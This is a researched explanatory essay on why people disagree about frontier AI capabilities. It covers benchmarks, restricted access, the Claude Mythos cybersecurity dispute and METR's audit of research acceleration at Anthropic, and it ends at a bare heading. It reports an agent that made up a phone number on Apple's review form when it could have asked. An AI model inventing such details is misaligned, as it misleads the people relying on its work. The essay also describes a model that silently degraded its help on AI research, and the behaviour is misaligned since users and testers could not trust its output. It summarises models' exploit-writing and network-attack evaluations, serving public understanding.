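# Why people still disagree about what frontier AI can do

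## What it means to say that an AI system can do something

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. In late 2026 the best-known ones come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most are large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Their developers then train them further to hold a conversation, write code or work through a hard problem. Many now also run as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step.

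People who follow frontier AI closely still disagree about what it can do. This is partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because the word "can" covers several claims that are easy to confuse.

### Capability, reliability and elicitation

A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions. The conditions belong in the definition because nobody uses a language model on its own. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, explain that the core of the model only turns a list of word fragments into a score for each possible next fragment, and that someone has to add a program that cuts text into fragments and a rule for picking among the scores. Developers often add hidden instructions and content filters too. Changing any of these parts can change how well the model does, and users of a commercial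 chatbot mostly cannot see them. So two people who argue about "the model" may have different set-ups in mind, or different models, as when Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

Reliability is how often a system succeeds at a task over repeated attempts. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, time and computing power to get a model's best performance. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

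Some papers do not separate capability from reliability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, counts a capability as present only if the average score stays clearly above a baseline across many phrasings of the question. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the probability that a model solves a task to sort tasks into those it practically never solves, those it solves reliably, and an unstable band in between. A task that a model solves one time in twenty therefore has no agreed label. It is simpler to report the success rate and the conditions without a label.

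What a system typically does can differ from what it is able to do. A chatbot may refuse every ordinary request for a phishing email but still write one for a user who finds a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round its training. Capability is also different from economic effects, which depend partly on how people use a system, and from forecasts, which are claims about systems that do not exist yet.

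### The logic of "can"

A claim that an AI system can do something is easier to prove than to refute. One genuine success proves that the system can do it, at least under the conditions in which it succeeded. A failure refutes the claim only if the testers tried adequately to elicit the ability, which is often hard to know.

Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary man, Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but nobody would conclude that he had lost the skill. Similarly, a model can score badly on a task it is able to do. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some reasons: a chance glitch in the generated text, an ambiguous question, or a scoring program that misreads the answer. *The Master Key Hypothesis* separates latent abilities, which the right prompt can bring out, from absent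 ones, which need more training. A latent ability looks the same as an absent one from the outside until somebody finds that prompt.

Finding out whether an AI system can do something costs money. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one Anthropic experiment, in which agents wrote a compiler, at about $20,000. They spent about $1,000 on their own experiment, in which they asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, drafted a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

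People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's own rules, the experimenters' approval step or a software crash, and once because the agent lost track of login credentials it already had. An automatic benchmark might have scored any of the five as a failure. The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's review form when it could have asked for one. The experimenters treat the run as evidence that the task is feasible, but warn that a single success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

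A model can give a right answer without a genuine ability to do the task. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34, the answer will be right but won't be evidence that the model can do arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin propose testing such cases by varying the question. The answer should change when the change matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when it doesn't, such as writing "plus" instead of the plus sign. A model that has memorised the answers from its training data will fail this test as soon as it meets an unseen question.

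They also ask for reliability before they credit a model with an ability, since even a program that emits random text will occasionally produce a correct answer. This is mostly compatible with the rule that one success is enough, because how much a success proves depends on the difficulty of the task. A single right answer about one vase is weak evidence, because a coin toss would be right half the time. But nobody produces a long working program or a computer-checked proof by luck, and if no one had published the solution before, memory can't explain it either. In that case, one success proves that the system could do that particular task. Showing that it can do tasks of that kind takes more cases.

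### When a system can do something and usually fails

Suppose a model succeeds at some task in 30% of independent attempts. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.028. So the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

When a model succeeds at a task in 30% of attempts, it is true both that it can do the task and that it usually fails. If many people each try the task once with that model, about seven in ten will see it fail.

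A model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but how useful that is depends on whether anyone can recognise the success. A programmer with good automatic tests can run the model ten times and keep the version that passes. A client who wants legal advice gets ten memos, about three of them sound, and may not know which three. If every attempt has to work, the model will almost certainly fail, because the chance of ten successes in a row is about six in a million.

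This calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. A model that scores 30% on a benchmark may always solve the same three tasks in ten and never solve the other seven, in which case repeated attempts won't help. Ten failures in a row are also poor evidence that a model never succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 5% will fail ten times running about 60% of the time.

OpenAI's statements about its own research agents illustrate this. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, according to newer company figures, agents had finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without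 help and had failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. An enthusiast can quote the September announcement and a doubter the November figures without contradicting each other, because the announcement describes what the system can do with a person directing it, while the figures measure how often it finishes alone.

The most widely cited measure of progress, the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, depends on a chosen success rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. At 80% success, the horizon should be shorter. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success and found that estimates extrapolated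 from METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's conclusion that the charts are wrong seems too strong, because the comparison is between an extrapolation from benchmark tasks and measurements on messier work. But it is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that an office could hand over to an AI.

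### Three questions that people mix together

When a striking result appears, people argue about whether it happened, what ability it shows, and what it means for work or safety. These questions need different evidence, and answering one does little to answer the others.

Establishing whether the result happened requires records and checking. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ask this kind of question in their title, *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* Until someone answers it, there is little point in debating what a $916 operating system would mean for programmers.

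The Anthropic compiler could compile the kernel of the Linux operating system, translating its source code into instructions that a machine can run, but people still disagreed about how to judge it. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics compared the product with what a competent compiler engineer would have written. Kapoor and colleagues judged that the experiment gave strong evidence that agents can work productively for long periods on well-specified tasks, and weaker evidence that the output meets production standards. The two camps used different criteria for the same program, and the experiment had not specified which one it was meant to test.

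How a capability affects work or safety also depends on facts such as costs, error rates and who would use the system. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time is of little use to a firm that wants dependable software, but it may be enough for a spammer who can submit hundreds of apps. This is roughly why the App Store experimenters told Apple about their result four weeks before they published it.

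### Granting the capability, disputing the effects

Some people accept that AI capabilities are improving quickly but still expect society to change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities will.

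The three authors use medicine as their example. One camp expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. The other replies that discovering drugs was never the bottleneck, since clinical trials take years. The three authors think this reply is correct but ends the discussion too early, because the next question is whether trials could become faster. Their view develops one that Narayanan and Kapoor laid out in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where even electricity and the internet count as "normal".

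Their view has some historical support. The newsletter Understanding AI retold the economist Paul David's account of the electric motor, which came onto the market in the 1880s but did not spread widely through factories until the 1920s. Owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around one central steam-driven shaft. The same article challenged a statistic that sceptics often quoted in 2025, that 95% of company AI pilots had failed. That figure applied to custom-built business tools. Pilots with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful use 40% of the time, though neither figure measures what the models can do.

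However, the analogy is imperfect because an electric motor could not help redesign the factory. People who expect a fast transformation think sufficiently capable AI will remove the bottlenecks itself, and the experience of the 1920s cannot rule that out. Two people can disagree about this prediction while agreeing on every test result to date.

Failed forecasts cause similar confusion. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that medical schools should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outdo them within five years. Ten years later, Mitchell notes, AI has replaced no radiologists, and they are in short supply. Mitchell's explanation is that researchers test AI on tasks, such as classifying an image, while a job requires someone to connect many tasks and adapt as they change.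 The failure of a forecast about jobs therefore doesn't show how well the software reads a scan.

### Uneven ability

Another source of confusion is commonly called by Mitchell's title. In people, skill at one thing usually predicts skill at similar things, but in AI models it predicts much less. Observers may draw conclusions about a model that would be reasonable about a person. If they see it solve a hard mathematical problem, they may assume that it can also plan a research project, and if they see it fail at a children's puzzle, they may assume that the mathematics was a trick.

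One of Mitchell's examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, yet every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems altered this way. Mitchell attributes such errors to how the systems learn. They absorb language by predicting words, without a body, drives of their own or any need to act in the world, so any internal picture of the world they form is unlike a human one. The Apple result shows that the models of 2025 were brittle, but it is weaker support for Mitchell's explanation, which is hard to test and gives little idea of which tasks today's models will get wrong.

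A second account gives a sharper prediction, that ability should fall as results get harder to check. Developers have driven recent gains in mathematics and coding with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its result passes a check. This method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR's November 2026 tests fit the prediction. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that models kept improving on checkable tasks, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan likewise see a "growing chasm" between checkable and hard-to-check work.

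Their evidence includes *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which expert reviewers graded two agent-written papers on a conference scale from 1 to 6. The papers got a 2 and a 1, and the reviewers criticized their poorly motivated experiments, lack of any new contribution and impenetrable prose. Two papers are a small sample. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents, each of which attempted 15 papers on open research problems. Under the strictest rule, which fails a paper for missing any requirement, nearly every score was zero. Yet even the weakest agents met between 44% and 53% of the requirements specific to the research problem, and 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a timestamped plan. Better instructions might fix the poor record-keeping behind some of those zeros, but the weak reasoning that the human reviewers described in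 the first study seems harder to fix with a prompt.

### What is settled in late 2026

A question is settled when informed critics have stopped disputing the answer, whatever the wider public believes. By that standard, it is settled that frontier models write working software, that agents complete some long technical tasks without help, that AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and that AI ability is uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models are improving rapidly in the capabilities that matter for AI research and development, and that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

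Critics still dispute how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones, how reliable agents are in ordinary work, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the last question, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so readers can't see some of the evidence.

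## Restricted access: people judge different systems

Some people disagree about what frontier AI can do because they have used different systems. One person might have asked a free chatbot questions, while another has watched a paid agent rewrite a program or works for a company with a model that the public can't buy. Each has real evidence, but it comes from different models doing different work.

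### Levels of access

Most people know AI through a free product. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, so roughly 17 in 18 users paid nothing. Americans mostly used chatbots to look things up, and on a simple factual question a much better model may give only a slightly better answer. A familiar product can also run on an old model. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed in April that ChatGPT's voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which placed it in the GPT-4o generation. People who assumed that voice mode used OpenAI's best model were therefore judging a much weaker one.

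Subscribers to paid agents such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code see AI do longer tasks, mostly programming. They also learn to stop handing over the kinds of tasks that fail, so their successes aren't a fair sample either.

Selected partners get a model before the public does, and sometimes the public never gets it. The partners can try it on their own software, which is about as realistic as a test can be. But the developer chooses the partners, who then decide what to publish.

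Outside evaluators are organizations independent of the developer that test its models or examine its internal evidence, as METR did at Anthropic in October 2026. They can give many models the same tasks, so their comparisons are fairer than a partner's impressions. However, the tasks are often artificial, and evaluators can test only the version the developer supplies.

A developer's employees see the most, including early versions, models without the public safeguards, and failures that are never announced. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the newsletter Interconnects estimated that Anthropic finished training that model more than two months before the public could use it. This is an inference from roll-out dates, which Interconnects calls imperfect. During such a gap, an employee and an outsider who argue about "the best model" mean different models, and the employee often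 can't share the evidence.

### Karpathy's argument

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, argued that differences in the systems people use explain much of the disagreement. As Axios' *The three realities of AI* summarizes his argument, many people let a single session with the free version of ChatGPT define their view of AI.

Karpathy added that progress had been uneven even among the best models. In the passage Willison quoted, Karpathy wrote that OpenAI's voice mode will "fumble the dumbest questions" while its most expensive coding agent spends an hour restructuring a whole codebase. Programming has improved fastest because automatic tests can check whether code works, which suits reinforcement learning, and because business customers pay well for it, so companies put more staff on it. If this is right, buying a subscription to the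 best model won't end the disagreement by itself, because someone who uses it to polish emails may still notice little change.

Several programmers' accounts fit the argument. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) dates the change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Fowler describes giving up writing code by hand around then, after almost four decades. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* surveyed more than 300 developers the following winter, and most told a similar story. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported Karpathy's warning that most agents were brittle and lacked basic reliability. Karpathy could use the best available tools both then and at the time of the later change of mind, so better access can't explain that change. Better models can explain it, although more practice with them may have helped.

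However, some people with good access and technical jobs still see a plateau. *The AI perception gap* (2026) describes a seasoned engineer who used the tools daily, had tried several models and ways of working, and felt the tools had barely improved in a year: "It can write some code, but it cannot do what I do." The anecdote is second-hand, but the writer reports constantly hearing the same from technical people. Karpathy's argument in its simple form doesn't explain such cases.

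One possible explanation is that the engineer's work consists largely of tasks that agents still can't do. If an agent fails at those tasks both before and after an upgrade, the upgrade will seem to make no difference. Another possible explanation is that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Dubach (2026) describes a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI while believing that they were 20% faster. Dubach cautions that the slowdown doesn't show how current tools perform, but considers the misperception the more robust finding. The developers erred towards optimism, so the trial gives at least as much reason to doubt enthusiastic reports as reports of a plateau.

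Tests are better evidence of whether the models themselves had stopped improving. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. So the engineer was wrong if "plateaued" described models in general, but may have been right about one job.

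In February 2026 Willison quoted the analyst Benedict Evans, whose rival explanation for light users has little to do with which model they get. Evans thinks that people who open ChatGPT a couple of times a week have no daily use for it, and he regards OpenAI's talk of a "capability gap" between what models can do and what people do with them as a way to avoid admitting this. He takes one purpose of OpenAI's advertising business to be giving free users the newest models. If that happens, Karpathy's account implies that many of them will change their minds, while Evans's implies that most won't, because they still won't have a daily use for ChatGPT.

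### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

A dispute over restricted access began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that almost nobody outside the company could try. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a weakness in a program, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of one. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

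Anthropic did not release the model publicly. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The aim was for defenders to repair their software before attackers had comparable tools.

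Outsiders could check a little of this. Anthropic described some flaws that maintainers had already fixed, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, which work as fingerprints of a document. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had that document in April. But a hash can't show how serious a flaw is, how many attempts it took to find, or whether an older model would have found it too.

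In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted an unnamed friend in cybersecurity who complained, "we have this powerful model, but you can't evaluate it yourself". The friend accepted that some of the results were probably real, but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much humans had helped. Marcus, who had not used the model either, bet that it was "probably not as bad as they say". He also credited Anthropic with restraint, and argued that only government oversight could distinguish justified alarm from advertising.

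Some of the alarm about Mythos went beyond what Anthropic had claimed. In April, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, called it "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the line in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, because Anthropic had not published enough to support it and because some devices, such as iPhones, are very hard to break into. People who read Wiblin's version of the claim could reasonably disagree with people who read Anthropic's about whether it was hype.

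### What the British institute found

The complaint that outsiders could not evaluate Mythos Preview was true of nearly everyone, but the AI Security Institute was able to test it on a series of security exercises. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

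They also tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take a human 20 hours. It was the first model to finish the simulation, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower".

The AI Security Institute concluded from these tests that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Its testers had directed the model to attack and given it access to the network. The simulations had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. However, the model's scores were still rising at the largest amount of computing the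 testers allowed, so the tests probably understated its best performance.

These results supported a substantial part of Anthropic's claim. They gave no support to Wiblin's.

### Was GPT-5.5 just as good?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that spring, and critics soon noted that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. No wave of disasters had followed GPT-5.5's launch, so they doubted that Mythos had ever been too dangerous to release.

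The claim of equality arose because, in the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as Mythos Preview had in the first round. But Anthropic had meanwhile supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview. The institute later reported that this version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two models that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons. The gap on "The Last Ones" is therefore weak evidence that the newer Mythos was better than GPT-5.5.

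Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June. Most of the benchmarks measure skill at developing exploits. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than the four-month gap suggests.

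Epoch AI identified two causes of the claim that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. First, some testers had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, whereas the partners had received a stronger version in April. Second, both models scored close to the attainable maximum on several of the benchmarks in the first comparisons, so those tests could no longer distinguish them. The institute had the same problem with its narrower exercises. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time, and so did GPT-5.5 once the testers lifted a limit on how much text it could process.

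The critics had read the published numbers correctly, but those numbers came partly from a weaker version of Mythos and partly from tests that were too easy. The public couldn't tell that some numbers came from the weaker version, because both versions had the same name.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic had claimed a leap in two skills, and the evidence for them differs. It is strong for developing exploits. The benchmark index supports that claim, and so does a comparison Wiblin cites, in which Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits for a version of Firefox and Mythos Preview produced 181.

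Epoch AI could not establish how large the advance in finding vulnerabilities was, because no good benchmark existed. It counted the serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations, which were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may reflect a much better model, but these organisations may also have searched far more than before, because Project Glasswing brought up to $100 million of credits. To distinguish these explanations, Mythos and an older model would have to search the same code on the same budget, and nobody published such a comparison.

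The closest thing to such a comparison comes from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Wiblin estimates that its monthly security fixes rose from about 25 in 2025 to about 65 in February and March, when it used new search tools with Opus 4.6, and to 423 in April, when it added Mythos. This suggests that the tools and the model each made a large difference, though the estimate was made by eye and the amount of searching may also have changed.

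The best-known counterexample is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, signed a contract for access to Mythos through a Linux Foundation project, but after he had waited for weeks, somebody else ran the scan and sent him a report on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. Stenberg's security team concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, including perhaps a dozen for vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos "was primarily marketing", but stressed that modern AI tools in general find security flaws far better than older software does.

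SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that security professionals disagreed about what the curl result meant. Some thought curl had been audited so thoroughly that little was left to find, and pointed to the more than 270 vulnerabilities that Mythos had helped find in Firefox. Others replied that a model as good as Anthropic claimed should have found more. The consultant Erik Cabetas had heard of similarly modest results from several organisations with access. Epoch AI took the curl result as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and thought Mythos's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter.

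Later findings count against the idea that curl had almost nothing left to find. In November an Anthropic scanning service, which doesn't disclose its model, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. By then they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 from all sources, compared with 188 published in the project's whole history up to May. Some of the 81 may have entered the code after the May scan, and the maintainers had confirmed others before it, but that single scan very probably missed some flaws. This fits poorly with the strongest version of Anthropic's claim, but one run by a stranger with unknown effort is poor elicitation and would be expected to miss flaws.

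On the evidence available by the end of 2026, Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview was a leap in developing exploits, and Stenberg's "primarily marketing" was too sweeping a verdict on the model. Stenberg and the other doubters had a better case on finding flaws, where nobody has shown a comparable leap. Marcus's friend was right to ask about conditions, because the unanswered questions about versions, budgets and human help proved to be the important ones.

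People also disagreed about the effects of Mythos. James Lewis, of the think tank CEPA, argued that the leading cyber powers had probably had similar abilities for years, at greater cost, and that their attacks already succeeded so often that Mythos might not make things much worse. His argument is consistent with every figure from the institute and from Epoch.

### What the release of Claude Fable 5 changed

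On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company was selling such a model less than three months after finding no safeguards sufficient for one. This fits Anthropic's explanation that the safeguards had improved, but a sceptic could also take it as a sign that the danger was never so great.

According to Anthropic, Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview. The difference was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screened requests. When they flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

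The public could now judge a model of this class for itself on most tasks, such as programming or financial analysis, without relying on Anthropic's word. But the April dispute was about cybersecurity, and Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive security tasks. Anyone who tried to test the April claims on Fable 5 would therefore have been testing Opus 4.8 instead.

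The same arrangement caused problems for professional testers. Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated Fable 5 before its launch and ranked it first on its general index with a score of 64.9, but Opus 4.8 had stepped in on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected other cases. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 93% (2nd place) when Opus 4.8 could answer the flagged ones, and 56% (94th place) when each refusal counted as a failure. On a test of long agent tasks, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of cases, and one of Anthropic's own tools recorded the switch only in a separate log. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions for 30 days.

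Both ways of scoring are valid. The 56% measures how Fable 5 did on those questions without help from Opus 4.8, and the 93% measures how the combined product did. A third figure, for the model without its safeguards, would be the most relevant to a debate about capability, but the public could not obtain it.

One safeguard was harder to work around. Anthropic had written in a technical document that Fable 5 would give less effective help with building advanced language models, and that users would not see when this happened. Interconnects objected that a model which becomes less capable without telling its user can't be trusted for such work. A tester in that field would also have underrated the model without knowing it. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible (Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

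Access to the Fable models remained inconsistent. US export controls took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks in June. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested its successor, Fable 5.1, in September, about 4% of the output text still came from other models.

### Weighing safety against public knowledge

The case for restricting Mythos Preview was that software makers need weeks or months to repair flaws, and an attacker with the same model could use them in the meantime. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Even if an older model with the same budget would have found many of those flaws, it made sense to let defenders look first. CEPA's Lewis thinks the alarm is overdone but expects such tools to benefit criminals and countries without skilled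 hackers of their own the most, which is a reason to be careful about general release in particular.

The benefit of restricting access shrank as competitors caught up. Once GPT-5.5 was on sale, keeping Mythos Preview from the public denied attackers only whatever it could do that GPT-5.5 couldn't. Wiblin, who had been among the most alarmed, came to think that broad access with strict safeguards would probably have been fine.

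As a result, the public debate relied for two months on a company's announcement, a few partners' testimonials and one government body's tests. People with no stake in the answer had the least evidence. Some of this was unavoidable, because a model's ability to write exploits is hard to demonstrate openly without giving others that ability. But much of the confusion came from omissions that protected nobody. Anthropic and the testers could have labelled the version of the model in every published score. Stenberg could have received the access he signed for. Comparing Mythos and Opus 4.6 on the same code with the same budget would have helped settle the question about finding flaws, and Anthropic could have published the totals without describing any of the flaws.

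Since 6 October, Anthropic has let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. It blocks fewer requests from those it approves. A sceptical researcher can now test the disputed abilities directly if Anthropic approves the application.

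## Company claims that outsiders cannot check

Security professionals approved by Anthropic can now test what its models do to software, but they can't check what the company reports about the pace of its own research or about models it doesn't share with outsiders.

A claim is uncheckable for a group if it is definite enough to be true or false but they can't get the evidence to tell which. For example, Anthropic claimed in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. That claim is definite, but the data behind it were inside the company. METR's staff could check it once Anthropic gave them access to the data, but nearly everyone else could not.

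A claim that outsiders cannot check may well be true. Vague claims have a different problem, because more access wouldn't settle them. Nobody can confirm that one model is "far more powerful" than another until someone specifies at what, and by how much. Other claims can be checked but haven't been yet, such as a long proof that a mathematician has just posted, which any expert with enough time can go through.

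Many company claims are vague and hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complained that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Claims about research speed are also hard to check because there is no standard measure, and METR had to build its own estimate from several imperfect ones.

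### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to those models. METR therefore audited Anthropic's records without repeating the tests.

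Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them.

METR could publish only part of this, mainly results from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that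 Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so a reader who saw only the benchmark analysis could reasonably remain doubtful. METR's confidence came partly from evidence that the public can't see.

Results from unreleased models can change how people interpret the released ones. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors. Someone who plotted only the released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule that out. Brinsa is more cautious. In his account, the internal models made a lasting change look more plausible than a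 one-off jump, but a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may have exaggerated the later increase.

METR also tried to work out what caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of these. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

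In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Outsiders already distrusted such figures. When an earlier Anthropic document gave a median self-reported speed-up of two times for heavy users, wunan replied in a LessWrong post, *wunan's shortform*, "I basically just don't believe it," citing METR's trial in which developers felt faster with AI but worked more slowly. That trial is a good reason to discount the Slack polls, but a much weaker reason to doubt an estimate based on benchmark scores. People who write code much faster may also still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

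News coverage made the finding sound broader than it was. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the summary of an Associated Press story said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, and METR was uncertain how far it applied to broader abilities. People who dispute the news coverage may not disagree with METR.

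### What Anthropic redacted

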